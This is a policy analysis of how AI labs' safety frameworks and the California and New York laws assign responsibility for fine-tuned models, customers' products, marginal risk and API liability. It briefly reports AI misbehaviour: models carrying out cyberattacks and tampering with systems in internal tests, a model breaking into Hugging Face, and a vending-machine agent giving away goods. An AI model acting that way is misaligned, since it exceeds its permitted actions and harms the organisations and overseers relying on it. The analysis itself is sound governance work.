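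The thresholds and Risk Report rules in version 3.4 do not mention customers' fine-tuning. Anthropic may well still filter training examples, since it promises to maintain its existing protections, but those sections no longer include the rule. At higher capability levels, Anthropic does recommend protecting against harm from "unauthorized" modification of models. This recommendation does not clearly cover a customer who fine-tunes Claude with Anthropic's permission and then misuses the result.

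Under Meta's framework, a model keeps its original risk rating after "non-material" modifications that make it more capable in a dangerous area, such as minor fine-tuning or new tools. Its safeguards must remain at least as strong. Meta has to write a new report only for larger changes, such as using substantially more computing power or adding tools that materially increase dangerous capabilities.

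The rule does not specify who does the modifying. If it covers anyone, the software firm in the earlier example, which fine-tuned a published model on medical notes, would inherit both the rating and the duty to maintain safeguards. Meta could not enforce that duty by technical means on a copy running elsewhere. The rule more likely covers only Meta's own changes, because Meta defines the models in its framework as ones "we are developing for deployment" and counts the computing in training and fine-tuning that "we" carried out.

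Meta does try to find out before an open release what outsiders could make the model do, and it would update its report after a major incident involving the model. So it counts outsiders' modifications as a risk of releasing the model, but it doesn't assign the duties that follow each modification. This approach makes practical sense because Meta cannot recall published copies, but it relies heavily on the tests done before release.

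Small changes can also add up. Suppose five firms, one after another, each make a minor improvement to the same open-weight model, and the last version is far more dangerous than the first. Each change might be non-material compared with the version before it. Meta guards against this in its own models by comparing cumulative computing when it updates them, but no lab keeps a running total across unrelated firms.

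### When an API customer builds the product

These documents cover API customers less than fine-tuners, though version 2 of the RSP contained one relevant rule. For models that required its stricter safeguards, Anthropic had to document how it would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different protections. This would matter for a cloud provider that resells Claude.

In version 3.4, the closest equivalent is the duty of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, to review "major contracts", such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The officer can catch a cloud provider that wants to switch off the filters this way, but the review is unlikely to cover the thousands of ordinary customers who accept standard terms.

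Anthropic also lets some trusted customers work without certain filters. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need answers that a general filter would block. Anthropic said in its 2024 plans that it would vet these customers for trustworthiness and for the benefits of their work. It called the vetting a "compensating control", meaning that knowing the customer makes up for the weaker filter. Because Anthropic has vetted these customers, it has more responsibility for what they do than for what an anonymous customer does.

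OpenAI's document for regulators has no separate clause on customers' products. OpenAI promises to update its risk report on a model covered by EU law if something seriously undermines the report's earlier conclusions. One example it gives is a change in how the model is used or integrated into "OpenAI's systems". A customer's systems, such as a bank's or a toy maker's, would not fit that wording, though OpenAI does not intend its examples to be a complete list.

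OpenAI considers a wider range of harms when it investigates incidents than when it predicts risks. It may learn of an incident from end users, regulators or the press, and from activity "on- or off-platform". For example, a newspaper report that a customer's product helped someone plan an attack can trigger OpenAI's incident procedure.

Labs have a reasonable case for saying little about individual products in their frameworks. A filter on the developer's servers can block a recipe for nerve gas whichever customer's app sent the request, so the lab doesn't have to inspect every app. Filtering works less well when the danger depends on context. A single persuasive message about an election may be harmless, but a customer's software could send a million of them under false names. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring after release may deal with such manipulation better than testing before it,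 but only the customer can see where the messages go.

### How large the harm must be

OpenAI's document for regulators covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. These include the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Under this wording, OpenAI's model does not have to be the only or main cause for the risk to count, so the definition can include harm that passes through several companies.

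Meta made a similar change in April 2026. Its first framework mostly asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which Meta now defines as being the "essential controlling factor". The main test has since become whether the model would "substantially contribute", as a material factor. Under the old test, a developer could point to the fine-tuner, the stolen laboratory equipment and the attacker's own skill, and conclude that its model was not decisive. The new one brings the developer's accounts closer to the idea of causation in Porter and colleagues' work, where several parties can all be causes of the same harm. (A model can still reach Meta's critical level by uniquely enabling an attack.)

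Counting only harm from a "single incident" excludes some very large total losses. Suppose criminals use a model to defraud two million people of $1,000 each. They would steal $2 billion in total, but if every fraud is a separate incident, the largest incident is $1,000. Meta's framework handles this case better because it lists large-scale scams as a catastrophic outcome. OpenAI's figures are only examples of severe harm, so OpenAI could choose to count the scams too.

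Meta considers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to repair. An outcome is net new if people could not achieve it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses nearly the same criteria and adds that the harm must be measurable. Zvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework therefore applies only to specific, named dangers, so a danger that nobody has thought of, or knows how to test for, will not trigger any safeguard.

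The objection is a strong one, but staff need some measurement to know when a model has crossed a threshold. A rule against every unknown danger would be hard to apply on the day of a release. Meta still lists emerging risks that it cannot yet test properly, such as attacks using swarms of drones, and it can place a model at its critical level if the model brings new catastrophic risks that Meta cannot adequately describe or limit.

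The frameworks exclude most of the harm described so far, so a lab could follow its framework fully while its model caused a good deal of ordinary damage. The Grok images victimised many people, but Meta's or OpenAI's criteria would probably have excluded them because they involved no weapon, major cyberattack or loss of control. The case of the girl who fell ill after her father followed a pharmacy app's advice would not count either.

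This omission is deliberate. Anthropic wants to keep the RSP focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Meta sends gradual or partly repairable harms to other safety processes, because it wants a framework that staff can implement and base on evidence. Both are sensible reasons for a separate document, but they don't show that the other processes are strict enough. A usage policy mainly restricts what people may do with a model, and usually doesn't require the developer to hold the model back until it meets a particular standard.

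### What California and New York require

Voluntary frameworks came first, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's and New York's laws and the EU AI Act. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to a *frontier developer*, which is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliated companies, have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

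California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP counts the computing used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes by the developer. If a lab uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP at first and another 2 × 10^25 on later training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. A hospital that spends 10^20 FLOP fine-tuning the lab's model does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing that the hospital itself used or intends to use. The law therefore imposes these duties on almost no fine-tuners, however dangerous their changes are.

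Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, which includes offering an API and publishing weights. Because a catastrophic risk can arise from the deployment itself, the law still treats the developer as involved in the risk after publication.

The definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

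Because of the words about oversight, the risk of a model attacking a power grid can count if the model acts by itself, but may not if a skilled hacker directs it at every step, even though the damage is identical and the hacker could not have done it alone. OpenAI's document is broader on this point, because it includes the risk of making large cyberattacks easier for malicious people.

OpenAI's wording on injuries is narrower than California law's. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would pass the state's threshold of 50, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but it would not meet OpenAI's example of more than 50 fatalities. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is open-ended, so the narrower example does not necessarily breach the law. The statute is still the better starting point for finding out which risks the company must manage in California.

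One of SB 53's three exclusions from catastrophic risk covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore need not count the danger of a model repeating a chemistry textbook. Another exclusion covers the lawful activity of the federal government, which matters when a developer supplies the military.

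The third concerns the risk that a model causes harm in combination with other software. That risk does not count unless the model materially contributed to the harm. If a criminal used a finished hacking program to shut down a hospital and a language model to translate the ransom note, the model probably would not have materially contributed to the shutdown, but it probably would have if it had found the flaw that let the program in. The law sets no percentage, and the cases in between will be difficult.

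Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The two laws now share most definitions, including the 10^26 FLOP and $500 million thresholds. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

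The bill that New York's legislature first passed was more specific about harm inflicted by someone other than the developer. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions are close to Thompson's two questions of whether someone contributed and whether they could have done otherwise. The amended law relies on California's simpler idea of material contribution, which depends less on what the developer could have done.

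SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so what they write there can become enforceable. This gives a lab a reason to write its legal document cautiously and put its more ambitious plans elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the two separate. Anthropic uses the plain meaning of catastrophic risk in the RSP and addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal computing thresholds. The separation limits both companies' legal exposure, though neither gives that as its reason.

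### Which omissions are deliberate

The table compares what each document covers. "No specific rule" means that general wording might still apply.

| Document | Routes covered | Fine-tuned versions | Customers' products | Harms below catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP 3.4 | Product surfaces, stolen weights, internal use | No specific rule for customers' versions | Review of major contracts; vetting for exemptions from filters | Left to other policies |
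| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (being rewritten) | External release; development too at Critical | Allowing fine-tuning can require a new review | No specific rule | Left out |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | External deployment; some internal use | No specific rule for outsiders' versions | No specific rule; incident reports can come from anywhere | Left out |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | External launches; some large internal deployments | No specific rule for outsiders' versions | No specific rule | Left out |
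| Meta's framework, version 2 | Internal, limited, closed and open release, each tested differently | Minor changes inherit the rating; unclear whether outsiders' changes count | API attacks included in tests; guidance for deployers | Left to other processes |
| SB 53; RAISE Act is similar | Any release to others, including weights; some internal use | Developer's own changes count towards 10^26 FLOP | Covered if the model materially contributes to a catastrophe | Left out |

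The last column shows the clearest deliberate choice. Anthropic also deliberately refuses to promise the industry-wide standards on its own, based on an argument about rival developers. California's exclusions, also deliberate, keep a developer from having to answer for public knowledge, government decisions or software in which its model played no real part.

The labs give no comparable reason for saying so little about customers' products and outsiders' fine-tuned versions. They may think that safeguards on their own servers are enough for customers' products, and that tests before release are the best they can do for fine-tuned versions. Both views are defensible, but a developer could still commit to specific steps without having to control every copy of its model. For example, it could commit to checking a sample of high-risk API products, or to repeating its tests when a widely used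 fine-tuned version turns out to be much more capable than the original.

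## When may a lab discount the risk that other models already pose?

A lab whose model turns out to be dangerous can still argue that releasing it would change little, because people can already get similar help elsewhere. This argument is about the model's *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds to what other models and tools already make possible. Its *absolute risk* is all the risk it poses after safeguards, regardless of what else is available. The same model's marginal risk can be large or tiny, depending on what it is compared with.

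Suppose a lab gives several groups of 100 beginners different tools and asks them to try a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. In the group using the lab's new model, 50 people succeed.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Successes with the baseline tools | Successes the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Books and search engines, no AI | 10 | 40 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 20 | 30 |
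| A rival's current model | 45 | 5 |

All three subtractions are correct, but a government would be misled if it used "5 more in 100" to judge how much AI has changed the danger, or "40 more" to decide whether to block this model while the rival's stayed on sale.

### What goes into the baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. For fraudulent emails, an assessor would first describe the threat, including who the criminals are and what they want. The assessor would then estimate how much fraud they already commit without such models, and how much of it existing defences stop. The last three steps are to look for evidence that the models let criminals do more, assess how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainties and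 assumptions behind the answer.

The steps that assess defences can change the result. A model that writes flawless scam emails adds little risk if spam filters block messages by sender, regardless of the prose. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that research insufficient to establish the marginal risk. The method allows comparison with closed models as well as with older technology such as web search, so an assessor still has to say which they used.

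Labs sometimes compare a model with the tools available at a fixed date instead. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives a beginner meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. Anthropic's threshold for entirely new biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. "Otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

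ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the two years between these baselines matter. OpenAI would count any help those models gave, while Anthropic would subtract it. (The two thresholds cover different weapons and different attackers, so neither is simply stricter than the other.)

OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement compares researchers' work with their 2024 baseline, rather than a 2021 one. For hacking, a model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, but OpenAI doesn't say as of what date. If a rival's model removed a bottleneck last month, somebody could argue that it no longer exists for OpenAI's model to remove. I doubt OpenAI intends this reading, but adding a date would rule it out.

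Meta and OpenAI also discount existing risk at an earlier stage, because their frameworks cover only outcomes that are "net new". OpenAI, which partly based its criteria on Meta's, says an outcome can be new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person who could achieve it. For example, a nerve-gas attack is not new, but one that a lone student could carry out for $500 might be. Both companies compare outcomes with what is possible without frontier AI, so a rival's release cannot remove a danger from the list. Similarly, SB 53's exclusion for public information lets a developer discount what a chemistry textbook provides, but not what a rival's chatbot provides.

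Rival models matter more for Meta's thresholds. Two equally capable models can both "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, but Meta still uses "uniquely enable" as one route to its critical level, and that test seems to allow a comparison with rivals. In the invented experiment, the new model contributes substantially to the 50 successes, but it hardly enables them uniquely when there were 45 successes with the rival's model. However, the "essential controlling factor" in Meta's definition may contrast the model with the attacker's other resources more than with other models, so the rival's result may not decide whether the new model meets the test.

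For each frontier model, Meta picks a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', tests them, and includes the results in its published report. A reader could use the results to estimate how much risk a new model adds, whatever baseline Meta used for its decision.

### Five releases, each 10% riskier

A baseline that includes every model already on the market rises each time a lab releases a riskier one. If the riskiest available model scores 100 on an index of expected harm, and labs then release five models in turn, each 10% riskier than the one before, the baseline rises to about 161.

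| Release (invented figures) | Risk index | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

Suppose an existing model scores 100 for risk, and five labs in turn each release a model that scores 10% higher than the last. Each lab can truthfully report that its model is only 10% riskier than what exists, but the increases compound, so the fifth model scores about 161. A rule that allowed up to 15% more risk than the latest model would permit all five releases. A 15% limit measured from the original 100 would block the second, which scores 121. After the fifth release, another lab could release a model that also scores 161 and report no marginal risk.

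A fixed baseline prevents this ratchet, but it can produce odd decisions. A small lab's model at 121 would fail the 15% limit even if a rival's model at 161 were already on sale. Blocking the small lab's model might prevent very little harm, and the lab's customers might move to the rival's riskier model.

An old baseline also becomes harder to reconstruct over time. A test against the tools of 2021 needs volunteers who will work without AI, and a web search in 2026 can return pages that AI wrote. A 2023 baseline is difficult because companies withdraw old models. Defences change too, so a hacking skill that would have been devastating in 2021 may be less useful once companies have fixed the weaknesses it exploits.

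Sometimes the baseline is a forecast of what would have happened without AI. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress from slowing. For example, if progress would have slowed from 100 units a year to 40 without the tools but stayed at 100 with them, it would be 2.5 times as fast as forecast but no faster than before. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and steady progress gives less reason to expect one.

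A lab could publish its results against both a fixed baseline and a current one. In the example, the public can see from the 61% how far the danger has grown, while the 10% is closer to the effect of the last lab's decision. It is harder for the lab to choose which baseline to use when deciding whether to release a model.

### What Anthropic has to disclose

A footnote in version 2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. Anthropic therefore slightly overstates its earlier policy when it describes it as a commitment to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whether or not other labs did the same. Version 3, from February 2026, made the footnote's idea central to the policy.

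The stated reason is a *collective action problem*, in which each party does what is sensible for itself but together their choices leave everyone worse off. Anthropic acknowledged that no lab had yet paused alone while less careful ones continued, but considered that situation likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic also argued that one company may be unable to meet the strictest safety requirements. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. That is a good reason not to promise such security, but to justify building a model that needs it, Anthropic must also argue that others would build such models anyway.

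Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" limits which risks count. Those from a dangerous model whose weights are already public clearly do, but those from a model that a rival plans to release may not, because a law or an agreement might still prevent the release.

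Anthropic must make four extra disclosures if it considers the industry-wide absolute risk high and relies partly on a marginal risk analysis to go ahead. It must explain what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and how that comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe any benefits of keeping its models available or developing better ones, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The last requirement is unusual because a company that uses its competitors' bad behaviour to justify going ahead must show that it is trying to change it.

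If Anthropic judged the industry's risk to be moderate, it could rely on the comparison without making these disclosures. Anthropic makes that judgement itself, although outside reviewers may examine it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of any Risk Report.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board and the Trust. When marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so the officer could decide what counts as major and therefore whether a report needs the Board's and the Trust's approval.

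Anthropic promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat, whatever its competitors do, and to disclose any significant risk a model poses, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. In the August 2026 report, it raised its absolute rating of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests. A purely marginal rating could have fallen instead if rivals' models had behaved even worse that summer.

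### When OpenAI can lower its safeguards

Under the marginal risk section of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may adjust only the safeguards against the same type of danger. For example, it could not weaken its protections against biological weapons because a rival's hacking model lacked safeguards.

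OpenAI can make the change only if it judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 30%. The comparison with the rival would let OpenAI weaken its filters until they stopped only 31%. If every lab followed this rule, their filters could become almost as weak as the least careful lab's, but no weaker. The condition about overall risk is probably stricter. If OpenAI has a hundred times as many users as the rival, weakening its filters would make dangerous answers available to many people who would never have looked for the rival's model.

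In ordinary release decisions, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This includes public evidence of how well other developers protect models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI has no separate duty to acknowledge publicly that it has taken this risk into account. The group could in principle accept a somewhat weaker filter because similar models are already available, without using the marginal-risk section or meeting its conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, which might reveal such a decision, but it can summarise or redact them.

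The framework's marginal-risk section has had a practical use even at the highest level since OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking in September 2026. If a rival released an equally capable model without protection, OpenAI would have grounds to consider weaker safeguards for Astra. In August, however, OpenAI accepted "great cost and delays" to secure its research systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of models intended for release, and OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold at that point. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the marginal-risk section may change.

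### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models particularly affect the baseline of existing risk, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. In December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in 2024 and at about three months on average in October 2025. It measured the lag differently each time, so the lag did not necessarily shrink by nine months.

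If downloadable models trail closed ones by six months, for example, a closed model released in January has a downloadable equal in July. From then on, its developer can argue that filters on the January model stop few determined attackers. It cannot make that argument about a new model it releases in July, which will have no downloadable equal until the following January. The discount therefore applies mainly to a lab's older models, while the frameworks mostly cover the newest.

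A general gap in capability between models is only a rough guide to any particular danger. An open-weight model may write software nearly as well as a closed one but contain much less information about viruses, especially if its developer removed that material from the training data. Comparisons of released models also leave out the models that labs keep for internal use. SC Media reports that Anthropic had developed two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model by August 2026 and was using the better one heavily inside the company.

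The natural baseline for a lab that plans to publish a model's weights is the open-weight models people can already download. OpenAI made this comparison when it tested its gpt-oss models before releasing them in 2025. A closed model is a poorer baseline because its developer can still filter requests and ban users.

### Who answers for the total?

Thompson objects to the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, because if every lab can point to the others, no lab has to answer for the risk they create together.

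Suppose there are two labs, and the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is 2% if both keep strict safeguards, 9% if one drops them and 10% if both do. Once both have dropped them, each lab can truthfully say that, given the other's decision, its own adds only 1 percentage point. But together they have added 8 points, which is 6 more than the sum of their two claims.

Anthropic replies that one lab's restraint may leave the total risk unchanged or even raise it. In the example, if one lab alone restored its safeguards, the risk would fall from 10% to 9%. But if that lab also lost customers, money and influence to the careless lab, the risk might rise above 10%.

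How much harm a lab prevents by restricting its model depends on how readily people switch to another one. Suppose a lab's filters turn away 100 would-be attackers. If 95 of them get the same help from a rival model, the filters prevent 5 attempts, but if only 60 do, the filters prevent 40. A well-funded group will probably switch, while someone acting on impulse may not. A lab that discounts a risk because other models already pose it should have some evidence about how many people would switch. The existence of a rival model is not enough.

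The claim that restraint makes things worse holds only if the lab is more careful than whoever would take its place, and if its safety research or political influence reduces other labs' risks by more than its own models add. Anthropic may meet both conditions, but it has an obvious commercial interest in believing that it does. It at least has to argue the point in public, as part of its required disclosure about benefits.

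Marginal reasoning applies much less well to accidents than to misuse. An attacker who cannot use one model may turn to another, but no rival's model would have broken into Hugging Face if OpenAI's model had not. Suppose five labs each have an independent 2% chance of a catastrophic accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is about 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one lab eliminates its own risk. The other labs' accidents do not make that reduction smaller, unless the lab's caution leads those labs to take more risks.

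Anthropic tries to address the collective problem with two conditional promises about models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as needed for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying development if necessary.

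In the two-lab example, promises of the second kind could keep both labs strict, as long as each could verify what the other was doing. With six labs, a single careless one would release Anthropic from the promise, even if the other four were as careful as Anthropic. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on each developer's choices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* argues that in a world with many capable developers, how each of them builds AI "matters enormously". For instance, whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer installed and how the developer tested them. That is true of any one model, but an attacker stopped by one model's safeguards may still find another model with weaker ones.

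Both companies want outsiders to help solve the problem. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which frontier developers must argue for their models' safety and whether the arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the labs, along with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring and coordination easier. A regulator with authority over both labs in the example could compare 10% with 2% and require strict safeguards from each, which neither lab can do alone.

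## What do labs pass on to API customers, and can the customers carry it?

The safety frameworks leave most ordinary harm, such as bad medical advice or an unfair job rejection, to other documents. For API customers, the main ones are a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and required precautions, and the commercial terms, the contract that sets who pays when something goes wrong. The labs use both to pass a good deal of work and cost to their customers.

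### What the customer has to do

Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier example had built its app on Claude through the API instead of on a fine-tuned open-weight model. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, recommending a dose to a particular patient is a high-risk use. A qualified person with the authority to change the answer, and a licence if the law requires one, would have to review it before the father saw it. The pharmacy would also have to tell him that AI had helped produce the advice.

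A pharmacist's review might well have prevented the girl's illness, but it is expensive. If the app receives 5,000 dose questions a day and a pharmacist needs two minutes for each, the reviews take about 167 hours, a full working day for 21 pharmacists. Few companies would build the app if they had to pay for that many.

The pharmacy could instead offer only general information, which Anthropic exempts from review. The app could show a table of doses by body weight and let the father find his daughter's row. If the app asks for her weight and gives him the number from that row, it has made a recommendation. The pharmacy therefore has to build software that can distinguish the two in free conversation, where people mention weights and symptoms without being asked.

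Anthropic applies the same rules to recommendations about individuals' credit, insurance, housing and employment, among other things. In an earlier policy update, Anthropic limited the rules to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses, so a firm selling CV-screening software to employers might have thought itself exempt. The current rules apply to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation.

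OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are looser about advice. A customer may not offer tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but OpenAI doesn't say that the professional must see every answer first. It might be enough for a pharmacist to write the app's rules and check a sample of answers each week. OpenAI does require human review when a customer automates high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, credit and employment. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that the company does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, whose users must exercise their own professional judgement about patients.

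The companies differ more sharply over children. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bars customers from using the API in any product that under-18s are likely to access. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement allowed minors to use its services with a parent's consent, and Anthropic allows products for minors that follow extra guidelines. Under those terms, a homework app for children could run on Claude but not on the Gemini API. Whichever model it chooses, the customer has to find out who its users are, because the lab can't tell from a question about fractions whether a child or a teacher typed it.

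Customers are also responsible for what their agents do, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic holds whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for keeping its actions within the policy. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A shop that deployed such an agent under the ordinary terms would probably have to absorb the loss.

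### Who pays under the contract

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and must warn its users to check factual statements. Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate. Each party's liability to the other is normally limited to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither can claim for indirect losses such as lost profits.

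The limit does not apply to *indemnities*, which are promises to defend the other party against an outsider's claim and pay any judgment. The customer indemnifies Anthropic against claims related to use that breaks the usage policy and claims related to inputs from the customer or its users. The second category could be very wide, since every answer is a response to an input.

Suppose the pharmacy paid Anthropic $40,000 last year and let the app recommend doses without a pharmacist's review. If the family sues the pharmacy and wins $3 million, the pharmacy can recover at most $40,000 from Anthropic under the contract, and quite possibly nothing. If the family sues Anthropic and wins the same amount, the pharmacy may have to pay all of it. It would owe less to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract. The family signed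 neither document, so the terms do not stop it from suing either company and only determine how the two companies divide the cost.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement put even more responsibility on customers. It made them solely responsible for all use of outputs and required them to indemnify OpenAI against any claim related to their applications, whether or not they had broken a rule. A travel firm could follow every policy and still have to pay if its booking assistant invented a visa requirement and a stranded passenger sued OpenAI. A new version has since replaced that agreement. It keeps the 12-month limit, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Google's cloud customers must likewise defend Google if someone sues over the customers' data or applications, according to another automated ConductAtlas summary.

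The labs' own indemnities mostly concern intellectual property. If a novelist sues the pharmacy because Claude reproduced her work, or because Anthropic trained Claude on it, Anthropic will defend the pharmacy and pay the judgment, provided the pharmacy was a paying customer and followed the terms. Google Cloud also covers claims about training data and outputs, but only for listed services. The April 2026 list from Google Cloud (2026) includes generally available versions of Gemini.

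The labs exclude many claims from their cover. Anthropic does not cover claims that arise from the customer's inputs, from changes the customer made, or from combining outputs with other companies' technology. API customers nearly always combine outputs with other technology, though they lose protection only to the extent that the combination caused the claim. OpenAI withdraws its cover for outputs if the customer or its end users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. Under that wording, a customer might lose its protection because of one careless end user. OpenAI also does not cover customers that fine-tune a model on files they had no right to use, and Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* includes contract wording with a similar exclusion for fine-tuned Google models.

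Labs have a good reason to cover customers against copyright claims. They chose the training data and customers can't inspect it, so a cautious company might refuse to buy without protection. But customers can't inspect the causes of a model's medical errors either. Labs may treat the two differently because a copyright claim depends largely on what the lab did, while the damage from a wrong dose depends on where the customer used the model. Lawsuits from publishers are also easier to insure against than injuries in every trade that uses a chatbot.

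### What a system prompt can change

The easiest way for a customer to control the model is the system prompt, which affects the answers without changing the weights. The travel firm can use it to give the assistant a name, a cheerful tone and a list of hotels, and to tell it to discuss only travel. Labs train their models to follow such instructions even when an end user asks for something else, but this is a learned tendency that a persistent user may get round.

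The lab's rules take precedence over the customer's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the 2026 document that describes how the company wants the model to behave, lets customers widen or narrow many of its default behaviours. But customers cannot instruct Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, to withhold basic safety information when a life is at risk, or to help with biological weapons. A customer's prompt also doesn't affect the separate filters that the lab runs on its servers, so a security firm or biology laboratory that needs looser filters has to apply to one of Anthropic's verification programmes.

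Customers are allowed to withhold which model they use. Anthropic requires a consumer chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, but not that it is Claude. Someone harmed by the travel firm's "Sunny" may therefore not know which lab to complain to.

The pharmacy can't rely on a system prompt alone to meet its duty. It could write "never recommend a dose", and the model would usually comply. For a stronger safeguard, the pharmacy would need ordinary software outside the model, such as a program that holds every answer containing a number of milligrams until a pharmacist approves it. The pharmacy has to build that itself because the lab doesn't control the screen where the answer appears.

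### What the lab can still see and stop

Anthropic monitors use of its models, blocks some outputs as the model produces them, and can warn, slow down or ban a customer. It can also demand information about who the customer is and what it is doing. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI could ask a customer to suspend an end user who broke the rules, and could suspend the user itself if the customer failed to act promptly. Google Cloud can suspend a customer that does not fix a violation within 24 hours, according to ConductAtlas.

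These clauses give the labs powers that they generally aren't obliged to use. Anthropic "may" suspend access, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses if it does. A pharmacy couldn't easily argue that Anthropic broke the contract by failing to notice that the app was giving out doses.

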